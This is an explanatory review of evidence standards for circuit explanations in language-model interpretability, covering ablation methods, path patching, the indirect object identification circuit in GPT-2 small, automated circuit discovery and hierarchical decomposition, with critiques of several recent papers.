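# Standards of evidence for circuit explanations in language models: level-by-level decomposition and ablation tests

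## What a circuit explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model and produces no description of what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an interpretability gap, meaning that people know far more about what models can do than about how they do it.

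A circuit explanation claims that a few of a model's internal parts, and the connections between them, produce one particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually test this claim by ablation. They replace the output of a part of the model with something uninformative, run the model again and measure how the behaviour changes.

The word "circuit" comes from work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for a set of features and the weights that connect them. Here, a feature is a direction in the network's activations that tracks one property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. Researchers studying language models kept the word but mostly worked with larger units that are already defined by the models' architecture.

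### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a term used in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream after any layer is the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers up to that point. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

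The layers alternate between attention and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and a head's job is to move information from one position in the text to another. At every position the head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at another position gives a match score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Those weights are the attention pattern. The head then averages the values according to the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. With A_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j, and x_j for the stream at position j:

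head output at position i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

In the formula, the weights A determine where the information comes from, while the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from there and what it adds at the destination. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are independent. Much bad interpretability work comes from looking at one and guessing the other.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back into the stream.

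### Graphs, circuits and the logit difference

Since every part adds to the same stream, any part can affect any later part. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the parts, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first can enter the input of the second. A circuit is a subgraph (some of the nodes and edges) that a researcher claims is responsible for a given behaviour.

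Researchers choose what counts as a node. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads as nodes in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The model has 156 nodes if each head and each MLP layer counts as one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 such nodes in more recent small models, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they counted single MLP neurons instead. Even 156 nodes allow about 10^47 subsets, too many to test them all when looking for a circuit.

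Researchers also need a number that measures the behaviour. The most common choice is the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. For example, if the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" a logit of 11.5, the logit difference is 3.5. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, "Mary" is then e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". These figures are invented but realistic. Over 100,000 prompts of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

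The logit difference is useful because it splits into contributions the same way the stream does. Suppose the 3.5 consists of 2.4 from head A, 1.6 from head B, −0.9 from head C and 0.4 from everything else. This split is exact only if one holds fixed layer normalisation, a rescaling step just before the unembedding. Subtracting head A's contribution leaves 1.1, but running the model without head A may give a different result, because the later parts receive a changed input. If head B's contribution rises from 1.6 to 2.8 in that run, the measured difference is 2.3, and a researcher who looks only at the drop will think that A contributed 1.2. So a part has a direct effect on the logits, which one can read off the sum, and an indirect effect through the parts downstream, which one can find only by running the model.

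The logit difference also does not capture changes that affect both names equally. An ablation that lowered both names' logits by ten would leave the difference at 3.5, although the model might no longer be answering with a name at all. The average probability of the right name in the GPT-2 experiments was only 49%, so much of the probability went to tokens other than the two names.

### Location, role and algorithm

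*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit study as locating a circuit and then interpreting it as an algorithm that people can understand. This is a fair description of common practice, but it glosses over the gap between the two steps. A finished circuit explanation usually makes three claims. The location claim is that the computation happens in these parts and not elsewhere. The role claim assigns each part a job. The algorithm claim is that these jobs together carry out a particular procedure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions, using the terms causal relevance, causal role and mechanistic organisation, and point out that the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a part does.

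An explanation can be right about which parts of a model matter and wrong about what they do, as an invented example shows. A model answers prompts like "Is 7 plus 4 odd or even?" A researcher ablates its parts one by one and finds two that matter, an attention head and a later MLP layer. The logit difference between the right and the wrong answer is normally 4.0. Ablating either part reduces it to about zero, while ablating everything except these two leaves it at 3.8. These results support the claim about location, which we will assume is true. The researcher then proposes the obvious mechanism, in which the head carries the two digits to the end of the prompt and the MLP layer adds them to get 11, which is odd.

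In fact, this model never adds anything. The head carries one bit for each digit, odd or even, and the MLP layer checks whether the two bits differ. Both role claims and the algorithm claim are therefore false. The model's answers cannot reveal the mistake, because the two procedures agree on every pair of whole numbers. Ablation cannot reveal it either, since removing the head ruins both procedures equally. Copying the head's whole output from one prompt into another would also produce the same answer under either procedure. The researcher has to compare the head's outputs for prompts such as "7 plus 4" and "9 plus 2", which would differ if the head carried digits but not if it carried only parity.

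Even if the answers always agree, the mismatch matters as soon as anyone uses the explanation for something other than predicting answers. For example, an engineer who wanted to repair the model's addition would go to this MLP layer and find no addition there.

Similar cases occur in real models. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, adds and subtracts clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less probable, while the largest drop for any other type of prompt was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Information about the task was also readable from the heads' activations. Many papers would have called the leading head an addition-or-subtraction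 head on this evidence alone.

Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction "add", this should have moved the model towards the sum. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the copied activation came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. The head therefore carries something broader than the choice of operation. The full transfer test covered roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, without complete confidence intervals, and other parts of the model may well hold a portable "add" signal. Still, the location evidence for this head was about as good as such evidence usually gets, and it did not establish the head's role.

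The algorithm claim can fail even where the roles are right. Hu and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience. During the delay before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in the motor cortex of both hemispheres hold the plan. Each side's role is clear, but not whether it works alone or depends on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. They had to compare the two disruptions to learn that either side can hold the plan and restore it to the other.

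Claims about where a model performs a task also warrant some suspicion. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models, then tested each task with its own circuit ablated and with other tasks' circuits ablated. With one common method of scoring the parts, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. With another method, the gap was 5.4 points. Most of the circuits did matter to their tasks, but they consisted largely of parts that matter across tasks, so calling one "the addition circuit" wrongly suggests that its parts are specific to addition.

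### Why a plausible story is not enough

Much of the older evidence about language models, including attention patterns, comes from observing them as they run. An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not what the head does with the information it finds there, even though the pattern can look like a record of what the model was considering. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found some heads that attend to the right name and raise its score, and others that attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. Attention patterns alone would not distinguish the two groups. Barez and colleagues trace the dispute over whether attention can explain a model's output back to 2019, soon after transformers came into wide use.

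The other common method is to collect the inputs on which a neuron or direction responds most strongly, called its top-activating examples, and look for what they have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators gave the same direction in BERT, an early transformer, very different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. The method also yields plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions, because people can easily find a theme in twenty sentences.

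All this evidence is correlational, and the trouble with correlation inside a network is easy to state. Suppose an early head sends the same signal to two later heads, X and Y, and only Y affects the answer. X's activity will track the answer perfectly. No amount of watching will reveal that X is idle, but replacing X's output and seeing no change will reveal it at once (so long as nothing else has stepped in to compensate). Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the general form. Treat the network as a causal graph, choose a metric m and an internal value z, and compute

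effect of z = m(z at its natural value) − m(z set to some other value)

with the input unchanged. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the normal run and 0.9 with the head's output replaced, the effect is 2.6. What the "other value" should be is a real choice, and the answer can depend on it heavily.

An intervention supports a causal claim, but a narrower one than papers tend to make. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using Judea Pearl's three-level causal ladder. The lowest level covers associations, such as "this activation predicts refusal". The second covers the effects of interventions, and the third covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as "the model would have refused this prompt if that activation had been different". Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. In their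 view, ablating a circuit shows that this ablation changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts. It does not show that the same would happen on other prompts, or that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour could have been disrupted.

### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

"Ablation study" has two meanings in machine learning. In most papers, it means removing part of a research method, such as a data filter or a term of the training objective, and usually training again to see whether the score gets worse. In circuit research, it means removing the normal output of one or more parts of a trained model, without changing its weights, to learn what those parts were doing. Only this second kind is evidence about whether a circuit explanation is true. A single paper can contain both. For example, researchers might remove heads from GPT-2 to test a circuit, then remove a step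 from their circuit-finding algorithm to see whether the algorithm needs it.

Such removals test two properties. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing only that part impairs the behaviour. In the parity model, the head and the MLP layer are each necessary.

A set of parts is sufficient if the model still shows the behaviour when the researcher removes everything outside the set. In the parity model, the head and the MLP layer are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone.

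A part can have one of the two properties without the other, as a simple example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows. Parts A and B both feed part C, and C alone feeds the output. If C needs both inputs, as in an AND gate, spoiling either A or B in a working run breaks the behaviour, but repairing only one of them in a broken run does not restore it. If either input is enough for C, as in an OR gate, repairing A or B alone restores the behaviour in a broken run, but spoiling only one of them in a working run does no harm. In the OR case, a researcher who only removes single parts would therefore find C but report that A and B have nothing to do with the behaviour.

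A drop in performance after a removal can also overstate how much a model depends on the removed part. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupted the birds' singing at once, but birds that lost the region permanently recovered their song over weeks. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream regions, so its effect overstated how much the song depended on the silenced region. A language model with frozen weights cannot recover as the birds did, so ablating part of it resembles the sudden silencing. Some of the measured damage may come from the disruption to later layers rather than from the loss of what the removed part computed.

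## Breaking a computation down level by level

Researchers cannot test every subset of a model's parts, so they use hierarchical decomposition. They first explain a behaviour in terms of a few large parts, then explain each of those parts in terms of smaller ones. This saves work because they don't have to look inside parts that turn out not to matter, but a mistake at one level carries over to every level below it.

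### Size, distance and abstraction

Papers use the word "level" in three senses. One is granularity, the size of the units. A researcher can ablate a whole layer, a single attention head, or just one of the head's three inputs, for example by changing the query input but not the key or value inputs. MLP layers divide into neurons, and activations of any kind divide into features. A component is any part that a study treats as one unit, whatever its size.

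A level can also be a distance from the output. The researcher starts at the logits, finds the components that write to them directly, then finds the components that feed those, and continues back towards the input tokens. The components can be the same size at every level.

The last sense of "level" is abstraction. Heads that do the same job form a class, and the classes correspond to steps of an algorithm. *S^3martCirc* (2026) goes one level higher and sorts classes into nodes that pass information along and nodes that transform it, which makes it possible to compare circuits for unrelated tasks. Ablation alone is not enough to determine whether four heads belong to one class, so researchers also have to judge whether the heads are similar enough.

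An explanation can be detailed in one of these senses and crude in another. For example, a list of 500 neurons is very fine-grained but doesn't explain what the neurons do.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how researchers found the earliest circuits by hand. They chose a behaviour that the model performs well and decided what would count as a node. They then alternated between intervening to find the nodes that matter and working out what each one does, and evaluated the result. When the levels are nested, researchers split the model into components, ablate each one, and keep those whose ablation changes the behaviour. They work out what each of these components does, then either break it down further or trace back from it to earlier components. What they learn about a component often determines where they look next.

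### How researchers found the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). They labelled Mary's name IO, the two occurrences of John's name S1 and S2, and the last token END. A simple algorithm would solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

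The prompts came from 15 templates. Each prompt had a counterpart with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which has no single right answer.

Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Patching a head's entire output mixes the head's direct and indirect effects, so Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which limits the change to chosen paths. They measured the effect of a head h on a receiver r (such as the logits or another head's query) as follows.

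1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and store the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with h set to its three-name output and every other head held at its original output. Record the value that arrives at r.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with that recorded value inserted at r. Let everything after r respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

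Step 2 freezes the other attention heads but not the MLP layers, which are recomputed. A "direct" effect on r in this study can therefore pass through MLP layers but not through another attention head. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

**From the logits to the Name Movers.** The first step was to measure every head's direct effect on the logits at END. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

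Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mostly to the correct name, with an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy what they attend to, the researchers passed each name through a head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding, as if the head had attended to nothing else. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads the Name Mover Heads. They called heads 10.7 and 11.10, which attend in the same way but lower the name's score, the Negative Name Mover Heads.

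**From the Name Movers' queries to the S-Inhibition Heads.** If a Name Mover copies whatever it attends to, the choice of Mary over John must happen in its attention, which depends on queries and keys. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the key at Mary's position could hold little useful information because her name comes early in the sentence. They did not test this before turning to the queries. Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four, the Name Movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. These heads are called S-Inhibition Heads because they normally steer attention away from the repeated subject.

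There are two ways to give such an instruction. The heads could send the name itself ("avoid John") or its place ("avoid the position where the repeated name first appeared"). The researchers built prompts that altered one of these signals, or both, and patched the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from those prompts into normal runs. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Replacing the names with random ones, so that only the position signal remained correct, left it at 2.45. Inverting the position signal while keeping the name correct took it to −0.99, and inverting both took it to −3.16. A simple sum fits all six conditions that they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

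logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

Here, position is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and token is 1, 0 or −1 if the name is correct, random or inverted. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the name. "Discard any name that occurs twice" is a fair summary of the result, though the heads do this mostly by signalling a position in the sentence.

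The S-Inhibition Heads mostly attend to S2, but their output contains the position of S1, so some earlier head must have written that position into the stream at S2. Wang and colleagues used path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values and found four heads. Two of them attend from S2 back to S1, and were named Duplicate Token Heads. The other two attend from S2 to the token just after S1, as Induction Heads do. Induction Heads, which were known from earlier work, raise the score of B when they have seen A followed by B and then see A again. They rely on Previous Token Heads, which record at each position what the preceding token was. Path patching into the Induction Heads' keys led to two of these.

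Patching the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from prompts with altered positions reproduced at least 88% of the damage caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads, compared with less than 8% when the prompts had different names in the same positions. This is good evidence that the position signal starts in the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads.

The finished circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes.

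| Class | Heads | What led to them | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Direct effect on the logits | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Direct effect on the logits | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name Movers' queries | Turn attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S-Inhibition values (0.10: keys) | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
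| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S-Inhibition values (5.8, 5.9: keys) | Give the same signal by another route |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction Heads' keys | Record the preceding token |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Ablation of the Name Movers | Copy the name when the Name Movers cannot |

The evidence is much better near the output than near the input. Wang and colleagues list several checks that they left out for lack of time. They did not examine whether the Duplicate Token Heads' query and key matrices detect matching tokens, or whether the heads' output comes from the model's position embeddings. They also skipped the weight-level analysis that would confirm how the Induction Heads work, and they do not know how heads known for predicting the next token come to supply a position signal instead. They call the three heads they reached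 through keys fuzzy, because their attention is spread over several tokens, and offer only a hypothesis about them. This unevenness is natural when researchers trace backwards, because they reach the heads nearest the output first and test them most thoroughly. They also need to have characterised those heads correctly to choose where to look next.

### When a large unit hides what its parts do

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.5, and two heads in the same layer, P and Q, contribute +2.0 and −1.8 to it. If later components do not react to the removals, removing the whole layer lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, to 3.3, because the two contributions nearly cancel. Removing P alone lowers it to 1.5, and removing Q alone raises it to 5.3. A researcher who ranked the layers by effect would put this one near the bottom and not examine its heads, although P and Q may be the two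 most influential heads in the model.

In GPT-2 small, layer 10 contains two heads with opposing effects: head 10.0, a Name Mover, and head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover. Ablating the whole layer would measure only their net effect, combined with that of the other ten heads. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with individual heads.

A single run of the model is enough to detect cancellation between direct contributions. The run gives every head's direct contribution to the logits, so one can look for large terms of opposite sign before discarding any layer. This check does not detect cancellation earlier in the model, for example when one head strengthens a later head's attention and another weakens it.

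Cancellation can also happen below the level of heads. Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 seem to push the logit difference in opposite directions depending on whether their output enters the S-Inhibition Heads through the values or the keys. Patching either head's whole output would show only the net effect. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives an example from small attention-only models with one head per layer. Projecting their weights onto a small set of directions and ablating the unneeded ones revealed structure inside the heads that a search limited to keeping or dropping whole heads would miss. This structure slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

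The opposite mistake is to look only at small units and miss what they do together. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2's MLP layers one at a time and found that only the first was important. But when they ablated the other eleven all at once, the model could no longer do the IOI task. They then left the MLP layers intact for all their main experiments. The claim that 26 heads perform IOI therefore assumes that every MLP layer is still running, and it attributes more of the task to the heads than these experiments can justify.

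### Losing a second route

A search can also discard an important component because another one can do the same job. Suppose that layers 4 and 6 are alternative routes to the output, like the inputs to the OR gate described earlier. The search ablates layer 4 first and discards it because the behaviour doesn't change. It then ablates layer 6 as well, which destroys the behaviour, so it keeps layer 6. When it goes on to test heads and neurons, it may describe the route through layer 6 perfectly, but it never returns to layer 4. If it had tested layer 6 first, it would have produced an equally tidy account of layer 4 instead.

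Real models seem to have many alternative sets of components that can each do the same task. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, searched for small sets of heads and MLP layers that are enough for the open model Qwen3-1.7B to answer multiple-choice questions in a given subject. For one subject they found 14 different sets, which together used 189 of the model's 476 components. Only 7 components appeared in all 14. A search that settles on one set early would miss most of the others. Some components also interfere with each other, so adding components can break a set that works. This is a second reason why the outcome of a step-by-step search depends on its order.

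A hierarchical search should treat "no effect when ablated" as a provisional result and retest the discarded units once it has found a circuit. For example, if the search kept layer 6 and discarded layer 4, but ablating both does far more damage than ablating layer 6 alone, it has missed a route through layer 4. Testing all pairs of large units is feasible, since a 12-layer model has only 66 pairs of layers. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the number of larger groups soon becomes too great to test.

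### Handing the loop to an algorithm

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of expert labour. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which automated the ablation part of the loop. The algorithm starts with the model's full graph, tries removing its edges, and drops those whose removal leaves the behaviour within a chosen tolerance. The remaining edges form the circuit. A person still has to name the heads and work out what they do. ACDC is also greedy: it never tests a dropped edge again, so it can lose a second route in the way described above.

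The compute it needs depends on the number of edges, which grows with the square of the number of nodes. Later methods tried to reduce this. Edge attribution patching, from 2024, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once instead of testing them one by one. This is fast, but the estimates can be poor. When Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran it on IOI in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, it finished in 21 seconds but produced a circuit that never rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one. Plain greedy removal is older but still competitive. In a comparison by Tsui and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B, an ACDC-style search scored 0.42 on new questions and their own method scored 0.38, on a scale where 1 means matching the full model and 0 means doing no better than with every component ablated. However, the size of the ACDC-style circuits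 was not fixed in advance, while most of the other methods had to work within a fixed budget.

Neither ACDC nor edge attribution patching usually looks inside a head or an MLP layer. Haider and colleagues search several granularities together. They attach a mask m, a number between 0 and 1, to every attention layer, MLP layer, head and neuron. The component's output then becomes

m · (output on the normal prompt) + (1 − m) · (output on a corrupted prompt)

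The corrupted prompt differs in the words that decide the answer. Training adjusts all the masks together, with a penalty for every component that stays on, and afterwards each mask is rounded to on or off. The search discards no large unit before examining its parts. This largely removes one weakness of step-by-step descent, but a little of it remains in the final step, because switching off a layer switches off everything inside it.

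On IOI in GPT-2, this method removed half of the attention layers, half of the MLP layers and 76% of the heads, and the remaining circuit still chose the right name 95.8% of the time. This circuit is hard to reconcile with the one Wang and colleagues traced by hand. The masks removed all attention in layers 6, 8 and 11, among others, where the hand-traced circuit has an Induction Head, two S-Inhibition Heads and a Negative Name Mover. Haider and colleagues conclude that IOI relies mainly on MLP layers. That seems too strong, because their circuit still contains about 34 heads, more than the 26 that Wang and colleagues listed.

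Part of the disagreement may come from the training objective, which rewards masks for scoring the right name above the wrong one by a set margin, as well as for matching the full model. The margin term favors removing components that work against the right answer, such as head 11.10. The pruned circuit's logit difference was 5.0, while the full model averaged 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' prompts, though the two sets of templates differ. A circuit can thus do the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. The method also finds nodes but not edges, so it cannot support claims such as "this head acts through that head's query", which are most of what makes the hand-traced circuit an explanation.

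Automated searches have recovered parts of the hand-traced circuit. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a search that found seven components specific to IOI, six of which are among the 26 heads. The paper presents this as recovering the known circuit, but the search recovered only part of it. The six heads are three S-Inhibition Heads, two Name Movers and one Backup Name Mover, all from the second half of the process. They include none of the heads that detect the repeated name. This may be because the search looked for components that one task uses and others do not, and detecting repetition is useful for many tasks.

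Results so far conflict on whether the abstract description carries over to other models, even if the particular heads do not. Haider and colleagues examined the heads that survived pruning in Llama 3.2-1B, a model from 2024, and found some that move the right name and others that inhibit the subject, much as in GPT-2. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares several models with about a billion parameters and reports that even the type of attention pattern responsible for IOI differs between them. Until further work resolves this conflict, the seven classes are best taken as a description of GPT-2 small.

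### A claim about 70 billion parameters

In the preprint *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) claim to have applied hierarchical decomposition to much larger models. Their method learns features for the MLP layers, graphs how they influence one another, and groups related features into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones. It then searches from the top down, using a second neural network to predict which clusters are worth searching. They report circuits for models of up to 70 billion parameters, including a 347-node circuit for modular arithmetic in Llama-70B that preserves 82% of the model's accuracy.

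There are good reasons not to rely on these results. The code is available only on request, so outsiders cannot rerun the work without asking for it, and the paper contradicts itself in several places. One table gives 28,400 seconds (about 7.9 hours) for the 70-billion-parameter run and another gives 28.4 hours, though the two tables agree for the small models. According to the text, the hierarchy makes the search efficient, but in the table of timings, removing it cuts the running time to 30% of the original. (The numbers would make sense if the column showed speed instead of time.) The discussion puts the similarity of modular arithmetic circuits across model families at 52% to 82%, but the table gives 68% to 82%. The paper lists parity and sorting among its tasks but reports no results for them. It also describes features with frequencies "corresponding to divisors of 113", but 113 is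 prime, so its only divisors are 1 and itself.

Some of these may be slips, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge other limitations, including that they leave out attention. For a task like IOI, that would exclude every head in the circuit above. Their method also depends heavily on early decisions, because it never looks inside a cluster that the second network rejects. The paper is an interesting proposal, but it does not establish that hierarchical extraction works at this scale.

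### Hierarchies of tasks

A hierarchy can also consist of behaviours, while the components stay the same size. Tsui and colleagues organised 24 simple behaviours of Qwen3-8B into three levels. The four families at the top were knowledge, arithmetic, grammar, and relations of time or order. Each family had three subtasks, such as geography, and each subtask had two specific tasks, such as naming a country's capital or its continent. The components were the same 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers at every level.

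The search started at the family level, where it considered all 1,188 components. For each subtask it considered only the components found for its family, and for each specific task only those found for its subtask. Relying on a single greedy circuit would therefore do the most harm at the family level, because any route it missed would be unavailable at every level below. To reduce this risk, Tsui and colleagues made as many as 24 attempts at each task and passed down the union of all the circuits they found. A component that matters only for capitals could still drop out at the family level, where prompts about capitals are a small part of the mix.

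The search found sets of components for tasks in knowledge, arithmetic and time, and three of these sets contained 36, 63 and 81 components. It found none for grammar, but it was short, used a single random seed and had at most ten prompts for each specific task. Tsui and colleagues accept that Qwen3-8B may still have a small grammar circuit.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. It runs separate searches over all types of relation together, over families of relations and over single subtypes, so the results at one level of this hierarchy do not limit the search at the next. Of the 80 heads in the shared circuits, 75 also turned up in at least one search on a single subtype. Independent searches take more computation than a descent through the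 levels, but agreement between them is evidence that the top-level results did not determine the lower-level ones.

In the Qwen3-8B study, each set of components that the search found gave the right answer 86% of the time on its own task and 8% of the time on tasks from other families. Tsui and colleagues tested each set by replacing every component outside it with its value from another prompt. The model then had to choose between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the other prompt. If the set contributes nothing, the model answers the other prompt's question, so the set scores close to zero rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

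## What an ablation removes and what it puts in its place

When researchers remove an attention head from a model, they replace its output with another value, because later layers still read the residual stream to which that output was added. Even omitting the output is equivalent to adding a vector of zeros. The measured effect of an ablation therefore depends on the new value as well as the old one.

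### Five kinds of replacement

Suppose a model continues "The keys on the table" with "are", and one of its heads adds 6 to the logit of "are". With "key" in place of "keys", the head adds 4 to that logit. Over a set of prompts with equally many singular and plural subjects, it adds 5 on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the later layers don't react to any change.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This deletes everything the head writes, including anything it writes on every prompt, so the logit of "are" falls by 6.

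Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, so the logit falls by only 1. The replacement removes what varies between prompts and keeps what they share, which here might be a signal that a verb comes next.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. If that prompt is the one with "key", the logit falls by 2. This also keeps whatever the two prompts share, but it inserts information from the other prompt, namely that the subject is singular. Some researchers pick the other prompt at random from the same set, while others write one that differs from the original only in the words that decide the answer.

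So the same head on the same prompt has an effect of 6, 1 or 2, depending on the ablation. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The head's whole contribution is 6, the difference between its contribution on this prompt and its average contribution is 1, and the part that depends on "keys" rather than "key" is 2. A head that added exactly 5 on every prompt would have an effect of 5 under zero ablation and 0 under the other two.

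Noise ablation adds random numbers to a value instead of replacing it. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to study how models recall facts. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they added noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower". The amount of noise determines how much information survives, so *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) classes noise ablation as partial. In a total ablation, as the paper defines it, the replacement carries no information about the current prompt.

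Zero and noise ablation can also give the later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training. Averages are usually safer, but they can cause the same problem. Suppose a head represents the day of the week as one of seven points on a circle. The average of the seven is the centre of the circle, which represents no day and never occurs in a normal run. Resampling would give the later layers a real but incorrect day. Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant value that reduces the model's performance on the task the least. They propose it as a solution to several of the problems below.

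### The prompts behind the average

If the researcher in the "keys" example had averaged over plural subjects only, the average would have been 6 and the measured effect zero, even though the head itself would have been the same. Replacing a head's output with an average removes only the information that varies across the prompts used to compute that average.

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues took their averages from the three-name prompts, which match the real prompts except for the names. The averages therefore keep the grammar, the position of each word and the fact that a name comes next. They don't keep which names appear or any signal that a name has occurred twice. The claim that 26 heads perform the task is therefore about choosing between names when the model already has what it needs to produce one.

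Averaging over a different set of text would test a different claim. Every real IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would keep some trace of the repetition, and a Duplicate Token Head might seem less important than it is. An average over ordinary web pages would remove even the signal that a name comes next, so the circuit would need additional parts to supply it.

This dependence remains even when researchers know exactly how a model works. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studies a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program rather than trained. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the letters. Positions are the same in every prompt, so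 resampling preserves this information and the circuit does not need to include the edge. The circuit must include it under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

Conmy and colleagues had used such compiled models to test ACDC and two other search algorithms. The algorithms searched using resampling ablation but were scored against the edges needed under zero ablation, and none of the three appeared to recover the circuit fully. Miller and colleagues instead scored them against the edges needed under resampling, and adapted the two node-based algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Much of the apparent failure had come from searching with one kind of ablation and scoring with another.

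### Nodes, edges and paths

Researchers also have to decide how far a replacement should spread. Suppose head A feeds two later heads, B and C. Ablating A as a node changes the input to both heads. Ablating the edge from A to B changes only what B receives from A, while C still receives A's normal output. B may pass its changed output to many other parts, so a researcher who wants to isolate the path from A through B to the logits must also ensure that B's change reaches only the logits.

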